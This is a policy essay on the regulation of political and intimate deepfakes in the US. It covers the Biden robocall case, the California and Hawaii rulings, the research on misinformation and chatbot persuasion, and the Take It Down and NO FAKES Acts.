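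Inserra is right about parody, but he does not estimate how much political AI content is parody. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an attack advertisement with a realistic AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying what he had told a reporter in an interview. A law that exempted satire might not exempt that advertisement.

The history of faked photographs is only partly reassuring. Diane Cooke of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the same hearing that in some studies people identified synthetic images about as well as by guessing (MacDonald-Evoy, 2025, *Arizona lawmakers consider election threats posed by AI*). If people cannot spot fakes, they can adapt only by trusting recordings less, which makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a damaging but genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle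 Citron named this the "liar's dividend". Inserra himself has warned that vigilance can turn into an unhealthy scepticism toward everything.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used "malarkey", a favourite word of his, and told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

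The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) shows how little effort the fake took. On the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed his script to an acquaintance, a street magician, who sent back two versions a little over an hour later. The magician made them with ElevenLabs software and received $150. Kramer then had his contractors display on the calls the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name. They placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening. The White House confirmed on Monday that the message was fake.

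Prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025. Inserra told the Arizona committee that the acquittal was due to "certain specifics" of the primary, which fits part of the defence. The Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction the vote, so Kramer's lawyers argued that it was a straw poll and that the suppression law did not apply. But they also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in the primary (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The argument about Biden's name matters beyond New Hampshire, because a cloned voice identifies a person even when the message doesn't name them.

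The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID, not for the deepfake. Kramer refuses to pay and may never have to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins, before a jury if the recipient wants one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the department has five years from the order to sue, or until September 2029 in Kramer's case, and that no interest accrues in the meantime.

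Better evidence for Inserra's position came a week after he testified, when a federal judge ordered Kramer on 21 November 2025 to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued alongside the League of Women Voters. The magistrate judge's recommendation, the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, a federal law on prerecorded calls, and two state laws, which require political calls to identify their sponsor and forbid callers to misrepresent where a call comes from. None of these laws was written with AI in mind. However, Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and nobody challenged their legal theories on his behalf. He told reporters that he would not pay this award either, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant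 Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

Existing law covered the robocall better than Kramer's acquittal suggests, though his actual punishment has been much lighter than the headline figures. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay the FCC $1 million, and that may do more to discourage the next such campaign than anything that has happened to Kramer. He was also an easy defendant because he lived in the United States and admitted what he had done, while prosecutors could do little against an operator in Russia.

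The law also came too late to protect the vote. Officials and journalists protected it by exposing the fake within a day, and all three voters who sued had recognised it and voted anyway. Those three are hardly representative of everyone who got the call, and nobody knows how many others stayed at home.

### Does misinformation change what people do?

Inserra's view that deepfakes have done little harm is part of a wider argument in *The Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, a paper the Cato Institute published in June 2025. He first objects to how misinformation is defined. Some researchers and governments count only provably false statements, but many also count misleading ones, and he thinks what is misleading depends on who is judging. The claim that COVID-19 justified long school closures, or a person's account of a bad reaction to a vaccine, could count as misleading. He says that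 under the broader definition, most human communication could be misinformation.

Inserra then argues that misinformation is rare. By some estimates, fake news makes up about 0.15 percent of the average American's media diet, and a small share of users see most of it. The figure comes from Allen, Howland, Mobius and colleagues (2020), who measured television, desktop and mobile use from 2016 to 2018. Their total included entertainment, so fake news took up closer to 1 percent of the time people spent on news. They also identified fake news by its publisher, which leaves out misleading stories in ordinary newspapers, and their data predate generative AI. Inserra's use of this measurement is also hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can define misinformation objectively.

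His evidence on belief is better. He cites a review of 180 surveys about misinformation and notes that more than 90 percent of them gave people no clear way to answer "I don't know". A respondent who has never heard of a conspiracy theory has to guess, and some guesses count as false beliefs. This is a good reason to distrust alarming polls, but it doesn't show how many people actually believe the claims.

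Inserra points to Russia's campaign in the 2016 election to argue that misinformation has little effect on behaviour. The campaign's posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users, but researchers who studied its Twitter accounts found "no evidence" that exposure changed attitudes or votes. The people who saw most of that material were already strongly Republican. Inserra also quotes researchers who say that the effects of misinformation are very hard to measure. He treats this as support for the view that the effects are small, but it is equally consistent with effects that nobody has detected.

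Some later work did find an effect. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that posts fact-checkers had flagged as false did little to reduce Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Factually accurate but misleading stories, often from mainstream outlets, reduced it about 46 times as much, mainly because far more people saw them. Inserra is therefore right that outright falsehood is a small part of the problem. Misleading content is the larger part, and he is probably also right that it is too subjective to regulate.

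Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, replied in the Byline Times article *Claims that Online Misinformation Fears Are Overblown 'Radically Understates' the Scale* that Inserra had missed the real danger. Higgins accepts that the term "misinformation" is confused. He is concerned about "disordered discourse", belief systems such as QAnon in which loyalty replaces evidence and members treat correction as betrayal. He argues that more speech does not help people who have stopped listening to outsiders. Higgins also appeals to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from interference, and positive liberty, which Higgins describes as the freedom to act meaningfully in the world. He argues that people overwhelmed by manipulation lack positive liberty.

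In an answer for the Cato Institute, Inserra agreed that people tend to believe misinformation that fits what they already think. He concluded that misinformation is "a symptom of disordered discourse, not the cause". He added that Isaiah Berlin himself had warned how easily rulers use positive liberty to justify domination.

The evidence Inserra cites does not show which way the causation runs. It may run both ways, since a steady supply of falsehoods its members like can keep a closed group closed. Averages are also a poor guide to such groups. Inserra mentions the man who took a gun to a Washington pizza restaurant because of an online rumour about child trafficking, and one such believer can do serious harm even when falsehoods make up only 0.15 percent of the average media diet. But Higgins offers no remedy that a legislature could enact. He wants "systems" that keep manipulative people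 from hijacking debate but does not say who would run them, which is the question Inserra cares about most.

### Chatbots, foreign campaigns and the midterms

Inserra wrote in 2025 that it is very difficult for political messages to have real impact. Experiments published that December weaken that claim for AI. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements typically achieve. A chatbot favouring Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

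Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This gives some reason to doubt that the truth will win an open debate.

The effect in a real campaign is likely to be smaller, because the volunteers in these studies had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, something most voters will never seek out. The experiments still weaken Inserra's claim that the danger is small, but they do not support the deepfake laws he opposes. The chatbots did not impersonate anyone. They persuaded people with arguments and factual claims, and a law against that would restrict ordinary political advocacy.

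Foreign influence campaigns that use AI have had mixed results. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention, which fits Inserra's view that misinformation is mostly ignored. The forged documents and planted articles suggest that AI helps more when a campaign can borrow the credibility of a real publication. In both cases a private company stopped the accounts, as Inserra would prefer.

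The November 2026 midterms cannot yet settle the matter. Election results do not show whether a fake changed a few thousand votes, and the research Inserra cites on Russia's Twitter accounts in the 2016 election was not published until 2023.

### How the California and Hawaii laws failed

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that such a video should be illegal, and that September he signed two laws, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

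AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Spoto 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, which limits platforms' liability for what users post. He did not rule on the First Amendment arguments, according to Legal Newsline. California has appealed.

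Mendez decided the challenge to AB 2839, which regulated speakers, on First Amendment grounds. The law let any recipient of "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who posted or reposted it. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. California compared the law to defamation and fraud laws. Mendez answered that defamation requires real harm to a particular person and fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie, whereas AB 2839 covered content "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's prospects.

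He therefore applied strict scrutiny. He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. He wrote that deepfakes can mislead voters and keep them from the polls, and cited the Biden robocall as one example. But California had not shown that milder measures would fail. Those measures included existing privacy and defamation law, public education, and crowd-sourced corrections like community notes.

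Judge Shanlyn Park reached a similar result in early 2026 on Hawaii's Act 191, which made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, reports that Park also found a compelling interest and considered "counter speech", answering false speech with true speech, a workable alternative. Park ruled against the Act even though it exempted fakes with a clear disclaimer.

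Both judges accepted the danger that Inserra plays down but still ruled against the laws. His legal conclusion therefore doesn't depend on his claim that deepfakes are harmless, and is stronger without that claim.

### The case for a narrower law

Calvert quotes the old rule behind counter-speech, that more speech is better than enforced silence "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. In New Hampshire there were two days to do so. A convincing fake released the night before an election might leave no time, and community notes would be little help, since the Oversight Board has found that they appear late.

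Mendez suggested some narrower laws that might survive. A state could punish false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also let only the injured candidate sue. A ban on false dates and places might not have covered Kramer's robocall, because its script gave the correct day of the primary and only implied that voting in January would use up a vote in November. Letting only candidates sue would have excluded the voters who won in court.

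A better model is the New Hampshire law against misrepresenting the origin of a political call. A state could extend it to video and online messages by making it illegal to knowingly and realistically impersonate a candidate or election official to mislead people about whether or how they can vote. Such a law would not apply to satirists, because they want the audience to get the joke. It would apply to human impressionists, so legislators would not need to define AI. Inserra could probably accept it, because he told the Arizona committee to target illegal acts narrowly and gave the example of a criminal who impersonates an election official to stop people voting.

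Arizona has taken a milder approach. Kolodin's HB 2394, signed in 2024, lets residents ask a judge to declare whether an alleged deepfake is real, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024). A declaration is a kind of official counter-speech, and its usefulness depends on how quickly the court rules. It could also help someone whose opponent dismisses a genuine recording as fake.

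Broader laws remain in force elsewhere because the California and Hawaii rulings do not bind other states. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. In January 2025, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban but did not decide whether it was constitutional.

### Labels, watermarks and provenance

Many legislators see disclosure as a compromise that leaves the fake up but tells viewers it is fake. Disclosure can take the form of a visible label, which tells viewers directly, or a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the image or sound that software can detect. It can also be a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file that shows how the file was made and edited.

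Inserra opposes mandatory disclosure. He argues that "AI" covers so many tools that a broad rule would put the same label on a malicious deepfake and a photograph with minor edits, making viewers suspicious of honest content. He also argues that a compelled label can ruin satire, which often works by looking real for a moment. Mendez agreed about satire, writing that AB 2839's required disclaimers would "kill the joke". Kohls's lawyers say the disclaimer had to be so large that it would not fit on his videos.

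Experiments support the worry that AI labels make people suspicious even of true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Readers assumed that the labelled headlines were written entirely by AI. Labels may also fail at their main purpose. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that people believed the label on a policy argument but were persuaded just as much as without it. Both studies used text, however. With a fake recording of Biden, the most important fact is that he never spoke the words, and viewers can learn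 that from a label.

Careful drafting can also meet some of Inserra's objections. The EU's AI Act exempts standard editing from its duty to mark AI output, and for evidently satirical work it requires only a disclosure that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. American courts might still object to the satire rule as compelled speech. A duty on AI developers to embed an invisible watermark would be easier to defend, because satirists would not have to say anything and viewers would not see a label. Inserra's testimony does not discuss invisible watermarks separately from visible labels.

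Inserra prefers voluntary standards and praises the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops provenance records. He likes that companies adopt different policies, because this gives users a choice. For provenance, these differences are a drawback, since a record is useful only if the next app preserves and displays it. Voluntary marking also leaves out the people most determined to deceive. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the unmarked false ones more accurate. If the same holds for AI labels, partial adoption could make an unlabelled deepfake more convincing.

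Cooke argued for a mandate before the Arizona committee, comparing watermarks to door locks, which a professional thief can pick but most intruders won't. The comparison is fair for casual misuse of commercial tools, though anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the watermark. It fits the robocall less well, because a person answering the phone has no file to inspect. A watermark could have helped investigators trace the voice, but the security firm Pindrop linked it to ElevenLabs by analysing the audio, with no mandate in place.

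## Federal laws on intimate deepfakes and digital replicas

Labels and watermarks leave a fake online, but Congress has required platforms to remove sexual deepfakes. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would extend removal to most realistic fakes of real people. Both measures rely on notice and takedown, which requires a platform to remove content after a complaint or face liability. Copyright owners have used a similar system since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

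Inserra's main objection to both is collateral censorship, in which platforms remove lawful posts because a wrong removal costs them far less than a wrong refusal. As an invented example, suppose that losing a lawful post costs a platform $5 and refusing a valid complaint costs it $500 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody sues. The platform then saves money by removing a post whenever the complaint has more than about a 1 percent chance of being valid. It also has no reason to spend more than $5 reviewing a complaint, because that is the most a review could save.

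### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, after the Senate passed it unanimously and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. In *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies*, DiResta, Franks and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first major federal law aimed directly at intimate images shared without consent. The Act makes it a crime to publish such images, whether they are real photographs or AI forgeries. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

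The Act also requires platforms that mainly host users' content to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

Inserra calls the Take It Down Act well-intentioned but criticizes its removal system. When Trump signed it, Inserra told the Cato Institute that "companies of all sizes will over-remove speech for fear of government punishment". The Act gives them good reason to do so. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that it protects platforms that remove lawful images, sets no penalty for bad-faith requests and gives users no right of appeal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the DMCA, by contrast, has a procedure for restoring posts and no fixed 48-hour deadline. The removal duty also covers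 more than the criminal ban, which excludes images of public concern, such as a news photograph of abused prisoners.

Still, a reviewer can see at a glance whether an image is intimate, and can reject a complaint about a fully clothed politician. But the reviewer can't see whether the person in an intimate image consented to its publication, so the risk of wrongful removal falls mostly on people who publish lawful sexual images of themselves, such as adult performers. Trump told Congress that he would "use that bill for myself too", which *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, treats as a sign of selective enforcement to come. The Act gives him no right to remove ordinary mockery, though a platform might remove it anyway out of caution.

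Inserra also worries about the Act's effect on encryption. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it can neither inspect a reported image nor search for copies. The Act exempts email but not encrypted messaging as such, so a company might weaken its encryption to avoid liability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the same concern while Congress was debating the bill. The Act requires only "reasonable efforts" to remove copies, which may excuse a company that cannot see them, but that limit does not apply to the duty to remove the reported image. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a service used mainly for private messages.

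Victims' advocates answer that the images stayed online under existing law. According to EFF, 48 states already had criminal laws against distributing such images. But those laws punish the person who posted the image, who may be anonymous or abroad. A Techdirt writer who studies sexual deepfakes reports that victims fear the images will appear whenever an employer or new partner looks the victim up. Convicting the person who posted an image does little to prevent this if the image stays online.

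An experiment at the University of Michigan suggests that voluntary policies don't solve the problem either. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people to X. They reported 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright violations. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

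Qiwei Li, the lead author, concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The study covers one platform and few images, but its findings weigh against Inserra's usual preference for voluntary rules. They also support his prediction of over-removal, because X probably accepted 25 invalid copyright claims. American law generally denies copyright to purely AI-generated images. Li warns that fast mandatory removal could take down other content too.

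Some advocates for victims shared that concern. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, led by the law professor Mary Anne Franks, welcomed the criminal ban but thought people would misuse the removal system. Li also points out that victims must still find and report each image, and report it again when it appears on another site. Removing identical copies helps little if someone can generate a slightly different fake in seconds.

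The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC had reminded 15 large companies of it the week before. It then warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. According to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, the FTC's chairman also asked platforms to consider hashing, which gives each removed image a code so that software can recognise it if someone uploads it again. In September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC invited complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline.

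None of this shows how many lawful images platforms have removed, so Inserra's prediction remains plausible but untested. Testing it would require figures that only the platforms have. Techdirt asked them to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many decisions they later reverse.

More is known about the criminal ban. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a Court Watch report on three successful prosecutions, each of someone who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would be as effective against a lone classmate or former boyfriend. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Inserra's main objection does not apply to prosecutions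 or seizures, because neither requires a platform to judge a stranger's complaint in two days.

### The right that NO FAKES would create

Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice, mostly in advertising. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a broader federal right to authorise digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, Inserra (2026) calls the Act a licensing regime for AI-generated content and a "drastic and dangerous assault on online expression".

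He says that after death the right passes to heirs or licensees for up to 70 years. Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a substitute text by Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, 70 years is the maximum. The right initially lasts ten years after death, and heirs can then renew it for five years at a time if they show recent authorised public use of the likeness. Most families couldn't meet that condition, but a film star's heirs easily could, because a film still on sale counts as use. While a person is alive, no licence may last more than ten years, or five for a child.

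Inserra objects that the bill exempts only a closed list of uses: news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and uses that are "fleeting or negligible". A realistic clip of a film star wishing a friend happy birthday might fit none of these. The First Amendment would still apply, but the person who posted the clip would have to go to court to rely on it, and the platform would probably have removed the clip long before then.

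Inserra's list leaves out an exception for documentary, historical and biographical works, which allows some fictionalisation unless the work gives a false impression of being authentic. This exception is the one most likely to protect his later example, an AI re-enactment of an event, which he warns the bill could chill "even if" the law technically protects it.

Inserra is more persuasive about the bill's vague wording. The bill requires commentary and satire to be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", conditions the First Amendment does not impose. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont said in committee that the bill was necessary to stop an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, Vermont's House representative, because the advertisement "was not satire". Welch is a sponsor of the Senate bill (U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of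 2026* (2026)), and Balint sponsors the House version, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026).

Welch's argument is incomplete, because the bill exempts criticism as well as satire, and an attack advertisement is normally criticism. But it shows that at least one sponsor expects the law to cover political attacks on a colleague. If an advertisement shows a politician saying things she never said, she may already have a defamation claim, though it would be hard to win. Under NO FAKES she could simply send the platform a notice. Labelling the video as AI-made would not be a defence under the bill. Inserra does not mention that provision, although it supports his case.

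Inserra overstates the bill's restrictions on tools when he summarises it as making "building a tool capable of making" an unauthorised replica illegal. The bill covers a tool only if its maker primarily designed it to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, if it has little other commercial use, or if its maker markets it for that purpose. A separate clause protects other tools that can make replicas. The bill would therefore cover an app sold for cloning one singer's voice but not a general image generator. Inserra quotes the "primarily designed" test correctly elsewhere in the same post.

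Inserra's example of an app that animates old photographs is harder to classify. The app works on any face, so it probably falls outside the ban, but each user chooses a particular person to animate. Anyone in a photograph could send a notice to the app store, and the store might remove the app rather than dispute the notice.

### Removal, filters and damages

Under NO FAKES, a complainant identifies the material and states a good-faith belief that it is an unauthorised replica and that no exception applies. The complainant can sign electronically. The platform must then remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. A user who wants it restored must sign a counter-notice in person before a notary, declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and agree to be sued in federal court. Even then, the platform may decline to restore the post. If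 it agrees, it must wait at least 14 days, and it must remove the post again if the complainant sues.

Inserra describes this procedure accurately, and the unequal burden is hard to defend. But he overstates the filtering duty when he says platforms must deploy "broad content filters" to find all current and future content containing the replica. Platforms that mainly host users' uploads must remove later uploads of the same work if they match its digital fingerprint, a code that identifies that particular file or recording. A new video using the same cloned voice would need a new notice. Matching still ignores context, so the filter could remove a copy that someone reposts to debunk it.

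A platform owes no damages if it removes the replica promptly after a valid notice and meets the bill's other conditions. If it breaks the law despite a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules, it owes $25,000 per work. Without such an effort, it owes $5,000 for every copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. An individual who knowingly posts an unauthorised replica owes $5,000 per work. In each case of liability, the victim can instead claim actual losses and the violator's profits, if these are larger.

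Inserra cites a trade group's estimate that roughly 1,300 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. At $750,000 per work, 1,334 works would pass that total. But that rate, and therefore the estimate, applies only to a service that has made no good-faith effort to comply, and only if users have seen or copied each work often enough to reach the limit. At the good-faith rate of $25,000 per work, reaching $1 billion would take 40,000 works.

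Even so, $25,000 is far more than a platform earns from almost any single post, so platforms still have an incentive to remove posts. The bill weakens that incentive in one case, by making a platform liable only for actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believed a recording was not a digital replica. That protection does not cover a platform that knows a video is fake but reasonably and wrongly believes it is parody, which is the mistake Inserra worries about most.

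### What copyright notices can tell us

Inserra uses the DMCA to predict how people would use NO FAKES. He says studies put the share of false or improper takedown notices anywhere from 5 to 70 percent, with many results in the middle. Those results depend on what researchers count as improper and whose notices they examine, so the range doesn't establish a typical error rate. In a 2016 study that Inserra cites on a related point, Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined automated notices sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent named material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, but nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. A questionable notice may still concern a real infringement, so neither figure measures how much lawful speech was removed.

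NO FAKES could lead to fewer or more wrongful takedown notices than the DMCA. Automated systems send most copyright notices, while a person who complains about a replica usually knows whether she appeared in the recording. NO FAKES would also penalise knowing misrepresentation, including a failure to consider the exceptions in good faith, by at least $25,000 per notice, while the DMCA sets no minimum. Inserra calls the penalties for bad-faith notices ineffective but does not mention the $25,000 minimum. On the other hand, deciding whether a fake is parody is harder than recognising a copied song, and powerful people have stronger motives to suppress mockery than to protect an old photograph.

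Inserra also cites Google's figures on Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask search engines to remove certain results about them. He says the figures indicate that around half of the requests are improper. They also suggest that Google reviews requests and refuses many of them despite the legal risk. This counts against his claim that every platform would have to comply blindly, although a small forum without Google's lawyers probably would.

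### Unmasking anonymous users

NO FAKES would let a complainant find out who posted an alleged replica. She would give a court clerk a copy of her notice, a draft subpoena (an order to hand over information) and a sworn statement that she will use the poster's identity only to protect her rights under the Act. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. No judge would consider whether the claim is plausible, and nobody would have to warn the poster before the platform handed over the name.

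Inserra notes that courts usually demand more before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Standards vary, but they generally require evidence, a weighing of the speaker's interests, or both. He worries about whistleblowers, government critics and people who help victims of abuse. An abuser could file a weak complaint just to get a name, and a later penalty for lying would not make the name secret again.

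He slightly overstates the problem when he says such users would have "no opportunity to defend themselves", because a platform can challenge a subpoena. Twitter challenged one issued under the DMCA's similar procedure, and in 2022 a federal judge let it withhold the identity of an anonymous user who had mocked a billionaire. But that user stayed anonymous because Twitter paid lawyers to fight. Requiring a judge's approval would protect users whose platforms won't fight for them, and would only delay people with genuine claims.

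### Performers and the bill's prospects

Supporters start from the threat to performers, who may lose sales if anyone can release a convincing new song in their voice. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) gives the example of a fake Drake and The Weeknd song. Protection varies by state. The law firm Fenwick reports that Matthew McConaughey has registered trademarks for elements of his voice and likeness, and that Taylor Swift has made similar filings. Fenwick doubts that trademark law is enough, since it was not designed for AI-generated content.

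The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station had broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire 15-second human cannonball act. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from his claim, because showing the entire act threatened his ability to earn a living from it. This reasoning applies well to a fake album but poorly to an attack advertisement, because a politician does not sell her speeches and the advertisement does not replace them.

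Sponsors also point to the exceptions for protected speech and the new counter-notice procedure, which appear in Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). The exceptions would matter in court but would have less effect on a platform that has no financial reason to consider them.

The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced on 20 May 2026 is the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, and it was placed on the Senate calendar on 24 June. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the latest action.

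Cogent Strategies reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns at the committee vote. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* adds that the senators with such concerns thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote. They could extend the reasonable-belief protection to parody and the other exceptions, and let a judge decide whether to unmask a user, while still allowing a singer to sue over a fake album.
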